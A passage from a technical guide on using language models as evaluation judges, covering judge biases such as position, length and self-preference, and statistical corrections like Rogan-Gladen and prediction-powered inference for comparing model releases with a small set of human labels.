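If a judge has no position bias and picks a given answer with probability *p* each time, its verdict reverses when the answers are swapped with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. A judge that ignores content and picks the first answer with probability *q* reverses its verdict whenever it picks the same position twice. Its reversal rate is *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is at least 50%. The Gemma 2 judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, the rate expected from a judge that ignores content and picks the first answer 88% of the time. A team that sees more than half of its verdicts reverse needs a different judge.

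### Length, formatting and confident tone

People often prefer longer answers, sometimes with good reason, so a judge is biased only if it prefers them more than people do. Mikhailov and colleagues' judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, and people chose it 60.2% of the time on the same comparisons. On overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often when one answer was at least twice as long. Longer answers also differ in content, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length.

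Ansari and colleagues found that doubling a medical answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. They had no ratings from doctors, so the longer answers may have deserved part of that gain. But they also cite an experiment in which some judges gave long answers high scores even after researchers paired the answers with unrelated questions.

If the support company's candidate typically writes twice as much as the incumbent, a length bias of the size Mikhailov and colleagues measured could account for its whole 4.4-point lead in the pairwise run. To check this, the team can compare the models on items where the two answers have similar lengths. If the candidate leads only where it wrote much more, people should read a sample of those pairs.

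Formatting habits also change between releases, as GPT-5.6 Sol's extra format failures on IFBench showed. Headings, bullet points and a confident tone may sway a judge because they often accompany good answers. Awuni and colleagues found that broad similarity of style didn't predict verdicts, but their measure doesn't capture lists, headings or hedging. A team can test its own judge on 50 stored answers by adding headings to some, deleting phrases such as "as far as I can see" from others, and counting how many verdicts change. The edits shouldn't change any facts. The team should also score the unaltered answers twice, as an A/A test.

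### The judge's own answers and its family

A judge may rate an answer highly because it resembles what the judge itself would write. Awuni and colleagues found some support for this. On average, judges assigned each token about twice the probability in answers from their own model family as in answers from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because a judge may also assign higher probabilities to good answers.

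A model's bias toward its own answers is difficult to measure because a strong model's answers may in fact be better. Four studies from 2026 separated bias from quality in different ways.

| Study | How it allows for quality | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Compares answers that two other models scored as equal | Of 20 judges, 8 favoured themselves, 9 did the opposite and 3 were near zero |
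| Ansari and colleagues | Compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of that answer | All 8 judges favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Compares judges with people and with unrelated judges | 9 of 12 pairings of judge and related model showed a preference, by 5.2 to 11 points |
| Awuni and colleagues | Compares a family's support from its own judge with its support from other judges | All 4 families gained, by 3.4 to 8.4 points |

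Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score twenty other models' answers to 100 general questions. They treated two answers as equal if their scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale, and had each of the twenty models judge such pairs in both orders. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74% of the pairs that included one. In similar pairs between other models, it picked a given answer both times in 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19%, compared with 42% for the others.

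Seven of the twenty judges did badly on a basic check, picking the better answer in fewer than 80% of clear-cut pairs. Of the other thirteen, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four disfavoured themselves by more than 8, and three were close to neutral.

Ansari and colleagues asked two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen an existing set of 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers, which appeared in random order without names. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers almost three places higher than the other judges did, while Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own only a third of a place higher. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own about one place higher, but the other judges already ranked them about second on average, so the gap could hardly have been larger. Self-preference also depended on whether the judge ranked or scored the answers. GPT-5.6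 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale.

Removing the models' names doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers repeated the judging on 200 of the questions with each answer labelled with its model, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Because the bias was smaller when the judges could see the names, the paper's discussion is wrong to treat this difference as the part of the bias that hiding names can remove. The judges evidently respond mostly to the text itself.

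The two studies don't settle whether judges favour their own answers. No doctors had rated the answers in Ansari and colleagues' study, so a judge that ranks its own answer above the consensus may sometimes be right. Yang and colleagues relied on GPT-5 and Gemini to identify pairs of equal quality. If those two overrate a model's answers, that model will seem to disfavour itself when it judges them accurately. Three experts who grouped a difficult sample by quality agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs. No model took part in both studies, so the difference in results could come from the models, the questions or the method. A team therefore can't tell from these results whether a new judge will favour or disfavour its own answers.

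Mikhailov and colleagues compared model judges with people most directly, although only one person labelled each pair. GPT-5 favoured answers from GPT-4 by 11 points. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7, so a judge that prefers its own answers doesn't always prefer those of related models.

Awuni and colleagues studied how much judges favour models from their own family. They compared models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families on 194 prompts, with a judge from each family deciding every pair in both orders, for 9,312 verdicts in all. No judge scored its own answers. A team can easily mismeasure this bias by comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, because some families give better answers. By that measure, the Qwen judge favoured its family by 16 points and the Yi judge showed no bias, but Qwen's answers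 were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers compared different judges on the same family's answers, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points.

Ansari and colleagues cite a study in which judges sometimes favoured clinical answers written by AI over answers written by people. The preference seemed to depend more on the answers' length and wording than on whether the judge could tell who wrote them. A support company shouldn't let a candidate model grade its own answers, and it should be wary of a judge that gives low scores to replies written by its best human agents.

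### Mistakes that the judge would make itself

A judge that misreads a policy page in the same way as the model that wrote the answer will pass the answer. Such shared mistakes are common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine judges evaluated the same items, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, when one of the five best judges was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with an overall rate of 38%.

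Judges from the same model family share more mistakes than judges from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, measured how strongly errors correlated across 21 judge configurations. The average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families.

This can distort a comparison between releases even when the judge favors no style. In the earlier example, the incumbent gave 60 wrong answers and the candidate 52. Suppose the judge passes every good answer and catches 80% of the incumbent's wrong ones, but only 60% of the candidate's because it tends to make the same mistakes as the candidate. It would report 48 failures for the incumbent and 31 for the candidate. The candidate would appear to lead by more than 4 points, when its real lead is 2.

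### What the remedies leave in place

| Remedy | Bias it reduces | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Showing both orders | Position | Length, style, family preference, shared mistakes |
| Length control | Length | Position, family preference, shared mistakes |
| Judge from another family | Preference for its own answers or family | Position, length, mistakes common to all families |
| Panel of judges | Quirks of a single judge | Anything the judges have in common |
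| Yes-or-no rubric with source text | Effects of style on factual questions | Some self-preference, misreadings of the source |
| Multicalibration | Position, length, family and other patterns in the labelled data | Patterns missing from the labelled data |

Showing the judge both orders doubles the number of judgments and discards information. A contradictory pair scores 0.5 even if the judge had a real but weaker preference for one answer. When Awuni and colleagues looked only at pairs with consistent verdicts, the family preference rose from 6.7 points to 21.1. That subset is not representative, so 21.1 isn't a corrected estimate, but it suggests that a high reversal rate can hide much of a family preference. It could also hide a real difference in quality.

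Length control estimates how the judge's preference changes with the difference in length, then calculates what the verdict would have been if the answers were equally long. This also removes credit for extra detail that customers value, such as instructions for returning a product when they asked whether they could return it.

A judge from another family is easy to find when the incumbent and candidate come from different providers, say OpenAI and Anthropic. An outside judge is also safer when both come from one provider, because that provider's own judge may not favour them equally. GPT-4o mini, for example, treated its own answers and GPT-4's in opposite ways.

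Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because their errors overlap. Kohli's calculation uses the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × correlation)

Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* had a correlation of 0.36 and were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 2.8. Three judges from different model families, with a correlation of 0.34, are already equivalent to 1.8. A team should therefore add a judge from another family before it adds another prompt for the same model.

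The evidence on whether a panel beats its best member is mixed. *SynthAVE*'s panel outperformed every individual judge. In Mikhailov and colleagues' test, a majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9, slightly below the best single judge's 49.4. A vote of all twelve scored 45.7, probably because it included much weaker judges. The mix of model families also matters. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel balanced between families with panels in which one judge was related to one of the two models being judged, and the winner changed in 18.5% of comparisons.

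A rubric alone doesn't remove self-preference. Ansari and colleagues' judges favoured themselves by 1.22 places with a rubric and, on a smaller sample, by 1.26 places without one. Their criteria, such as accuracy and clinical usefulness on a scale of 0 to 5, left plenty of room for subjective judgement. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found comparatively little bias on rubric items about following instructions, which are easier to verify. On the same medical test, one Gemma judge still overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points. Questions that the judge can check against a policy page should therefore reduce the bias, but the team can't assume they eliminate it.

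Yang and colleagues tried a related remedy for pairwise judging. The judge picked a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the response that won most of these criteria won overall. Across four judges with a strong self-preference, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The reduction was 70% for one judge, LongCat, and much smaller for the others. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before the verdict sometimes made the bias worse.

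### Multicalibration

A judge's confidence is calibrated if people prefer the first answer in about 70% of the comparisons where the judge is 70% confident in it. A judge can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for particular groups of comparisons. For example, when it is 70% confident in a first answer that is much longer than the second, people might prefer that answer only 55% of the time. Multicalibration adjusts the confidence until it is approximately right for many groups at once.

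*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes CaLLM, a method that corrects a judge's confidence without changing the judge. The judge first reports how confident it is that one answer is better. A language model, which can be the judge itself, turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents the text, and the method subtracts one list from the other. Using pairs labelled with people's choices, a program then finds groups of similar pairs where the judge's confidence is consistently too high or too low, and corrects it for those groups. The team doesn't have to name the biases in advance, though also telling the program which answer was longer reduced the remaining length error by a further 32% on average.

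In tests on five public datasets with an open model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, as the judge, CaLLM reduced the largest error in any affected group by a median of 64% for position bias, 60% for length bias and 46% for family bias. The other methods, which included averaging both orders and length control, achieved reductions of at most 36%, 22% and 31%. CaLLM's verdicts also agreed with people's more often than the uncorrected judge's did, by 4.6 points on average. However, on the two datasets of ordinary users' votes, about a third of the corrected verdicts differed from the person's choice.

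These gains depend on human labels, and the largest dataset had about 74,000 labelled comparisons. On the smallest, which had 709, errors of about 13% for position and 12% for family remained after the correction. A support company with a few hundred graded answers is much closer to the smallest dataset. CaLLM also works only on choices between two answers, so it can't correct the pass-or-fail verdicts that the company needs for its margin. It can correct only patterns that appear in its labelled pairs. If a new candidate writes in an unfamiliar way, the correction may not fit its answers until people have graded some of them.

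## Correcting the judge with a small set of human labels

A judge can score all 400 items in the support company's suite for both models within minutes, but some of its verdicts will be wrong. People can grade perhaps 100 of the items. The answers that both people and the judge score form the *calibration set*, which the company can use to measure the judge's errors and correct its scores. Correcting one model's pass rate is fairly simple, but correcting a comparison is harder because the judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's.

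### How the judge's errors change a score

Two numbers describe a judge that passes or fails answers. Its *sensitivity*, q1, is the share of good answers it passes, and its *specificity*, q0, is the share of bad answers it fails. *Youden's J* combines them:

J = q1 + q0 − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that passes every answer, or passes answers at random, has a J of 0, because it is as likely to pass a bad answer as a good one.

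Suppose both of the company's models answer 340 of the 400 questions correctly, or 85%. The judge passes 95% of the correct answers from either model. It rejects 70% of the incumbent's wrong answers but only 50% of the candidate's, because the candidate's wrong answers read better.

| | Good answers that the judge passes | Bad answers that the judge passes | Judged pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 323 of 340 | 18 of 60 | 85.25% |
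| Candidate | 323 of 340 | 30 of 60 | 88.25% |

The candidate appears to be 3 points better when the two are equally good. The judged pass rate, p, adds the good answers that the judge passes to the bad ones that it passes by mistake. If θ is the true pass rate:

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

For the candidate, that is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.8825.

The incumbent's judged pass rate is almost exactly right, but only by luck. The judge failed 17 good answers and passed 18 bad ones, so its errors nearly cancelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether the errors cancel depends on the true pass rate. With these error rates, they cancel at about 86%. If the incumbent were right only 60% of the time, its judged pass rate would be 69%.

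### Working back to the true pass rate

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) ÷ J

For the incumbent, (0.8525 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.65 = 0.85, the true pass rate.

Dividing by J matters most for comparisons. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the judged difference is the true difference multiplied by J. With a J of 0.65, a candidate that is 4 points worse would look only 2.6 points worse and seem to fall within the company's 3-point margin.

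Lee and colleagues favour this correction because a team can measure q1 and q0 on one set of answers and apply them to another with a different pass rate. Grading the incumbent's answers once and using the same error rates for every later candidate works only if the judge is equally good at recognising each model's good answers and equally good at catching each model's bad ones.

In the support example, the judge's error rates differ between the two releases. Applying the incumbent's rates to the candidate gives a corrected pass rate of (0.8825 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.65, or 89.6%, which widens a false gain of 3 points to 4.6. Suppose the candidate costs 6 cents more per answer, so the company needs a gain of about 3.6 points to recover its costs within a year. The company would correctly decline to switch based on the judge's raw scores, but based on the corrected scores it would switch and pay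 an extra $6,000 a month for answers that are no better.

The same shortcut can hide a real loss in accuracy. If the candidate were right only 81% of the time, the judge would score it at 86.45%, and the correction would put it almost 2 points ahead of the incumbent.

### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), does without sensitivity and specificity. It takes the judge's average over all the items and adds the average gap between people's grades and the judge's on the items that people graded:

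estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on graded items

If the judge passes 88.25% of the candidate's answers, and on 100 human-graded answers it passes 88 while people pass 85, the estimate is 85.25%. The method makes no assumption about the kind of mistakes the judge makes. But it needs people to grade a random sample of the candidate's own answers, so the company can't reuse the incumbent's labels.

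An unreliable judge can make the PPI estimate less precise than people's grades alone. A refinement, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = people's average on graded items + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on graded items)

At λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and at λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The software uses the calibration set to choose the λ that should give the narrowest interval. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that for pass-or-fail grades PPI++ with the best λ reaches the theoretical limit of precision. With 100 of the 400 answers graded, the 95% intervals for the incumbent's pass rate would be roughly as follows.

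| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| People's grades alone | ±7.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, with the incumbent's own error rates | ±7.8 points |
| PPI | ±6.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.8 points |

To compare two models, the team has people grade both models' answers to the same questions. Each question scores +1 if only the candidate passes, −1 if only the incumbent passes and 0 otherwise. People's grades and the judge's each produce such a score, and the formula becomes:

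difference = people's average score on graded items + λ × (judge's average score on all items − judge's average score on graded items)

In the support example, the judge's average would be about +3 points both on all the items and on the ones people graded, while people's average would be about 0. The judge's false gain cancels out, so the estimate is about 0.

### What happens when two models share one set of labels

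Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for the error that reuse introduces into the new model's corrected pass rate:

error = (θ × gap in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × gap in specificity) ÷ J

Here θ is the new model's true pass rate, the gaps are the judge's error rates on the new model minus its error rates on the model that people graded, and J is calculated for the graded model. For the support company's candidate, the formula gives (0 + 0.15 × 0.20) ÷ 0.65, or 4.6 percentage points. Dividing by J makes reuse especially dangerous with a weak judge, whose J is small.

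Fiedler simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points and a judge whose J was 0.3 for the first model. As J for the second model rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the shared correction became steadily less accurate, until it was worse than the uncorrected scores. PPI++ with labels for each model stayed fairly close to the truth throughout.

The second test used real answers from two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right answer. The benchmark's answer key stood in for human graders, so the true difference between the models was known. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for the comparison. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge. A positive number means Gemma 3 is ahead.

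| Method | Biology (true difference +4.8) | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared correction | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
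| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

In biology, the judge passed 99% of Qwen's good answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The uncorrected scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval became too wide to be useful because the judge's J for Gemma was only 0.09.

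PPI++ picked the right model but overstated that model's lead by about 10 points, and its intervals did not contain the true lead. When a judge is this weak, PPI++ gives it almost no weight and relies on the labelled questions, which probably happened to suit Gemma better than the rest did. The same thing happened in both subjects with Fiedler's second judge, Gemma 4 31B.

The mathematics result is more worrying in practice because there was little warning. J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for the gap included zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the gap between them, but does not treat a small gap as a guarantee. The support company would have trouble measuring the gap, because a random sample of 100 answers from each model contains only about 15 bad ones. That leaves a margin of error of about ±34 points on the difference in specificity,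 so the company would usually fail to detect the true gap of 20 points.

### Successive versions of the same agent

Fiedler compared two unrelated models. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested the situation a team faces at an upgrade, when it has labels for the older version but not the newer one. The study used 20 pairs of successive versions of coding agents and 250 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Three judges read each repair, and the project's own tests showed whether it worked. The uncorrected judges misjudged the difference between versions by 3.8 points on average. When Li corrected the newer version's score using the judges' error rates on the older version, the average error rose to 19.5 points. The correction increased the error in 59 of 60 comparisons.

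The judges were weak, with typical J values between 0.19 and 0.38, so some of the added error came from dividing ordinary sampling noise by a small number. When Li simulated judges whose errors didn't depend on the version, the correction still raised their error by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger judge, stopped responding partway through the experiment, but on the part it finished, reuse raised its error only from 3.5 points to 5.2.

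Li also found that, on the same tasks, the judges accepted failed repairs from the stronger half of the agents at a rate 21 to 26 points higher than those from the weaker half. This supports the assumption that a better model's wrong answers are more convincing, although 20 points would be a large gap for a single upgrade. The pattern also appeared in eight configurations of another coding agent on the same 250 tasks.

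### Verint's shared labels

Verint used the shared approach when it replaced Claude 3 Haiku. Casey and colleagues had three people grade 146 answers, drawn at random from the outputs of all the models under test. The answers were to Verint's own customer-service questions (55) and questions from two public question-answering sets, HotpotQA (66) and SQuAD (25). The team later dropped SQuAD because its sample contained too few wrong answers for calibration.

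They first used the grades to choose an automatic judge. The best of five scoring methods was a prompt that had Claude Sonnet 4 check each answer against the full source text. On Verint's own questions, it passed about 90% of good answers and 38% of bad ones, for a J of 0.53. A method that scored relevance passed 81% of both, for a J of about 0, so Verint could not have used its scores to judge correctness.

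The correction for the judge's errors was Bayesian, meaning that it treated the error rates as uncertain quantities and carried the uncertainty through to the result:

1. The team counted the judge's right and wrong verdicts and used them to describe a range of plausible values for each error rate.
2. A program drew one pair of error rates from those ranges.
3. For every answer, it calculated the probability that the answer was correct, given the judge's verdict and those rates.
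4. It averaged the probabilities for each model, took the difference between two models and added random variation for the size of the test set.
5. It repeated the draw many times and reported the middle 90% of the differences.

The third step assumes that each answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before the judge reads it, but the graders had found about 74% of the answers to Verint's own questions correct. The assumption pulls every model's score towards 50%. The judge passed 82% of Qwen3-32B's answers, and the method estimated that 61% were correct, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 84% with the same error rates. The assumption also shrinks differences between models. Each point of difference in the judge's pass rates became about 0.6 of a point in Verint's estimates, and would have become 1.9 points under Rogan-Gladen.

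Verint eliminated three models on these estimates, but only one of them, Nova Micro, was clearly worse than the incumbent on Verint's own questions, by 9.3 points. Verint chose Qwen3-32B and Nova 2 Lite. Qwen3-32B beat the incumbent by 9.8 points (90% interval 4.2 to 16.2) on Verint's questions and by 6.4 on HotpotQA. Nova 2 Lite beat it by 4.9 points (0.2 to 10.1) on Verint's questions and by 4.8 on HotpotQA.

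All of these figures depend on the assumption that the judge makes the same mistakes on every model. Casey and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because the judge can consult reference material, which makes it less likely to repeat a model's errors, but they say a judge without such material would need further testing. They had too few labels to test the assumption. The 55 grades on Verint's own questions were spread across about a dozen model configurations, or four or five each, and only 14 of the answers in the judge's final tally were wrong.

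The published estimates let us calculate how badly the assumption would have to fail to change the choice. They imply that the judge passed about 65% of Haiku's answers to Verint's own questions, so Qwen3-32B led by about 17 points before any correction. If both models had in fact answered 74% of the questions correctly, the judge's pass rate would have had to be 22 points higher on Qwen's correct answers than on Haiku's, or 64 points higher on its incorrect ones, to produce that lead. Fiedler's biology test had a sensitivity gap of 24 points, so a 22-point gap is possible but close to the worst on record. A sensitivity gap of 11 points would explain Nova 2 Lite's lead of about 8 points. The evidence that Qwen3-32B improved on Haiku is therefore much stronger than the evidence for Nova 2 Lite.

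Verint had to replace Haiku, so it needed a model that was about as good, and both of its choices were defensible by that standard. Grading Haiku and the two chosen models on the same 40 questions would have given it firmer evidence with 120 grades, about as many as it used.

### How many labels a comparison needs

Grading 100 questions for two models means reading 200 answers, which takes almost seven hours at two minutes each. The result is still imprecise. In the support example, the judge misgrades 35 of the incumbent's answers and 47 of the candidate's. If these mistakes mostly fall on different questions, the correction (people's score minus the judge's) is non-zero on about 20% of items. With 100 labelled pairs, its margin of error is:

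1.96 × √(0.20 ÷ 100) = 0.088, or about ±9 points

That is three times the company's 3-point margin. Reaching ±3 points would take about 850 labelled pairs, more than twice the size of the suite.

Using the judge at full weight is worse here than not using it. If the two models truly differ on 14% of items, as in the earlier comparison, human grades alone on the same 100 pairs give a margin of ±7.3 points. PPI++ would set the judge's weight, λ, to about 0.36 and narrow the margin to about ±6.8 points.

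In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) showed that when a judge scores many more items than people do, the share of human labels it saves is roughly the square of the correlation between people's item-by-item differences and the judge's. In the support example the correlation is about 0.44, so the judge saves at most 19% of the human labels, however many extra questions it scores.

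Real judges may do worse. The typical correlation in Li's coding comparisons was 0.21, which by this rule saves 4% of the labels. With 80 labelled tasks, PPI++ narrowed the interval by 5% compared with using the test results alone, while ordinary PPI widened it by a third. On a set of web-browsing agents, the correlation was 0.46 and PPI++ narrowed the interval by 13%. Judges help so little because two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. Only the tasks where their results differ help show which version is better, and in Li's data the judges were less accurate on those tasks.

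The reported interval can also be too narrow when the calibration set is small. In Li's simulations, a nominal 95% interval from PPI++ contained the true difference 89.5% of the time with 20 labelled tasks and 94.4% with 160. Li suggests 40 as a rough minimum. For small samples, Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random to estimate how large their average would be by chance alone.

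### Grading blind and agreeing on a rule

Graders should not know which model wrote an answer or what the judge decided. A grader who knows an answer is from the new model may read it more generously, and one who has seen the judge's verdict may be swayed by it, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is. The company can remove the model names, shuffle the answers and hide the verdicts. The same person should grade both answers to a question, so that a strict grader is strict with both models.

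Graders also need a common rule for borderline answers, and they usually find out where they disagree only by grading. Three Verint developers marked a set of answers separately and then compared their marks. One question asked how long a bank should take to respond to a reported problem with a cash withdrawal. The answer gave the 10-day limit for a provisional refund but left out the 45-day limit for the investigation. One developer marked it correct and two marked it incomplete. The three decided it was correct because the question hadn't asked for the extra detail.

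Another question asked which benefits a person could claim after voluntary redundancy, and the answer left some out. The developers first tried failing such answers only if the omission would cause the customer a problem. This left too many ambiguous cases, so they adopted a cruder rule that people could apply consistently. Under that rule, if the question asks for a list, an answer that misses any item is wrong.

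The rule must also match the one in the judge's prompt. Li's clearest example comes from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. According to the shop's database, GPT-4o completed 9 points fewer requests correctly than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but one judge, GPT-6 Sol, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude. The shop's policy forbade agents to use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn, which Claude did in every conversation. The judge was told to check whether the agent had followed the policy, and about a third of its reasons for rejecting Claude's successful conversations cited that rule. The database check did not test for this. Neither standard is wrong, so a company has to decide whether such a breach counts as a failure before grading starts.

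Human graders make mistakes too. One Verint developer misread a passage about pensioners and passed a wrong answer. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a team that treats such grades as the truth measures how often the judge agrees with the graders, not how often it is right. Even a small grading error rate can distort the judge's measured specificity. Suppose that the support company's graders wrongly fail 3% of good answers and make no other mistakes, and that the judge's errors are unrelated to theirs. Good answers then make up about one in seven of those marked bad. The judge passes most of them, so its specificity on the incumbent's answers appears to be 61% when it is really 70%. Having a second person check every answer the first one failed would remove most of this error with little extra work.

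### Choosing which items to grade

PPI's guarantee depends on choosing at random which answers people grade, and it no longer holds if the company's staff grade whichever answers look interesting. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a related method that lets a team check its results as the grades come in. Its simulations tested judges that were too generous, judges that shared errors, and judges that reversed their judgement on about 8% of items. The intervals remained valid each time because they relied on random human checks, and the judges' accuracy affected only the number of labels needed.

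Pairing helps with human grades as it does with automatic scores. If the company graded 100 of the incumbent's answers and 100 of the candidate's answers to different questions, the interval for the difference would be ±9.9 points, compared with ±7.3 if the questions were the same. When Gao and colleagues tested this on six sets of human-graded machine translations, using different items for the two systems raised the variance by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. Pairing also saves time, since a grader who has read the relevant policy page for one answer can use it for the other.

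Grading a larger share of the items on which the judge scores the two models differently may save effort, but people still need to grade some of the others. Suppose the judge scores the models differently on 84 of 400 items and the same on 316, and the models truly differ on 30 of the 84 and 26 of the 316. If people grade 60 of the 84 and 40 of the 316, the company has to weight the grades, as it does for oversampled types of question, so that each graded item counts as 1.4 items in the first group and 7.9 in the second.

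If people find a true difference on one of the 40 items where the judge saw none, the large weights move the estimate by 2 points. The interval would be about ±7.7, wider than the ±7.3 from grading 100 items at random. The best split, about 36 disputed items and 64 others, gives ±6.9, which is no better than random selection with PPI++. Li's results were similar. With 80 labelled coding tasks, the interval was 15.0 points wide when disputed tasks were more likely to be graded, compared with 14.2 for PPI++ on a random sample.

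Grading only the disputed items would be a serious mistake, because an item is not disputed when the judge passes both a well-written wrong answer from the candidate and a right answer from the incumbent. Disputed items are still worth reading as a quick way to find regressions the team can fix, but the company should keep those extra grades out of the estimate unless it weights them.

A random sample contains too few bad answers to measure the judge's error rates well. Lee and colleagues derived a rule for dividing the labels between good and bad answers that gives the narrowest interval for a corrected pass rate. For the incumbent, this works out to roughly 30 bad answers and 70 good ones, while a random sample would contain 15 and 85. The company can't know which answers are bad before they are graded, but it can sample more heavily from answers the judge failed and weight the results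 to correct for this.

### When to leave the judge out

Human grades alone are often as good as a corrected judge, and simpler to explain. Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than using the same labels for direct grading, assuming the judge can score an unlimited number of answers. At a true pass rate of 85%, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right about 91% of the time for the correction to be more precise. The company's judge catches 70% of the incumbent's bad answers, so the correction would be less precise than a plain average of the human grades.

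Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous answers is better. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human grading, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough. PPI++ requires less accuracy because it can reduce the judge's weight towards zero, but a judge with a weight near zero saves little work.

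A judge is more useful for deciding which candidates people should grade. Li recommends using judged differences to screen candidates and basing the release decision on human labels of both versions' outputs. The support company could use its judge to reject clearly weaker candidates and compare early drafts of a prompt, then have people grade one remaining candidate against the current version.

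For that last comparison, the company might grade the whole suite by hand. Reading 800 answers at two minutes each takes about 27 hours, which is little work for a switch that would save $6,000 a month. The judge would have nothing left to score, but the interval for two equally good models would still be ±3.7 points, as in any 400-item comparison like this one. To narrow it, the company would need more questions as well as more graders.

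## What to do when the judge itself is replaced

The judge is usually a commercial model too, so its provider can retire it. OpenAI will shut down two models that Mikhailov and colleagues tested as judges, GPT-5 on December 11, 2026 and GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027. A team that has fine-tuned a judge, meaning that it trained an OpenAI model further on its own examples, loses that judge when the underlying model shuts down. Researchers also lose judges in the middle of studies. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to score a set of Portuguese essays, then lost access to it before it could score the English ones.

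Teams also change judges by choice. They may want a cheaper one, since judging can cost more than the work under test. In a file-conversion test described in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as the conversions. A team may also want a better judge. The support company has good reason to look for one, because its current judge catches only half of the candidate's wrong answers.

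### Scores from two judges are not on one scale

Suppose the company finds a stricter judge that passes 90% of good answers from either model and fails 80% of the incumbent's bad answers and 70% of the candidate's. As before, both models really answer 340 of the 400 questions correctly.

| Judged pass rate | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 85.25% | 79.5% |
| Candidate | 88.25% | 81.0% |

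The new judge is better for comparing the two models because it cuts the candidate's false lead from 3 points to 1.5. But if the company compares the candidate's 81.0% from the new judge with the incumbent's 85.25% from the old one, the candidate appears 4.25 points worse. That exceeds the company's 3-point margin, so it would reject a candidate that saves $6,000 a month. If the new judge were more lenient than the old one, the same mistake could let a worse candidate through.

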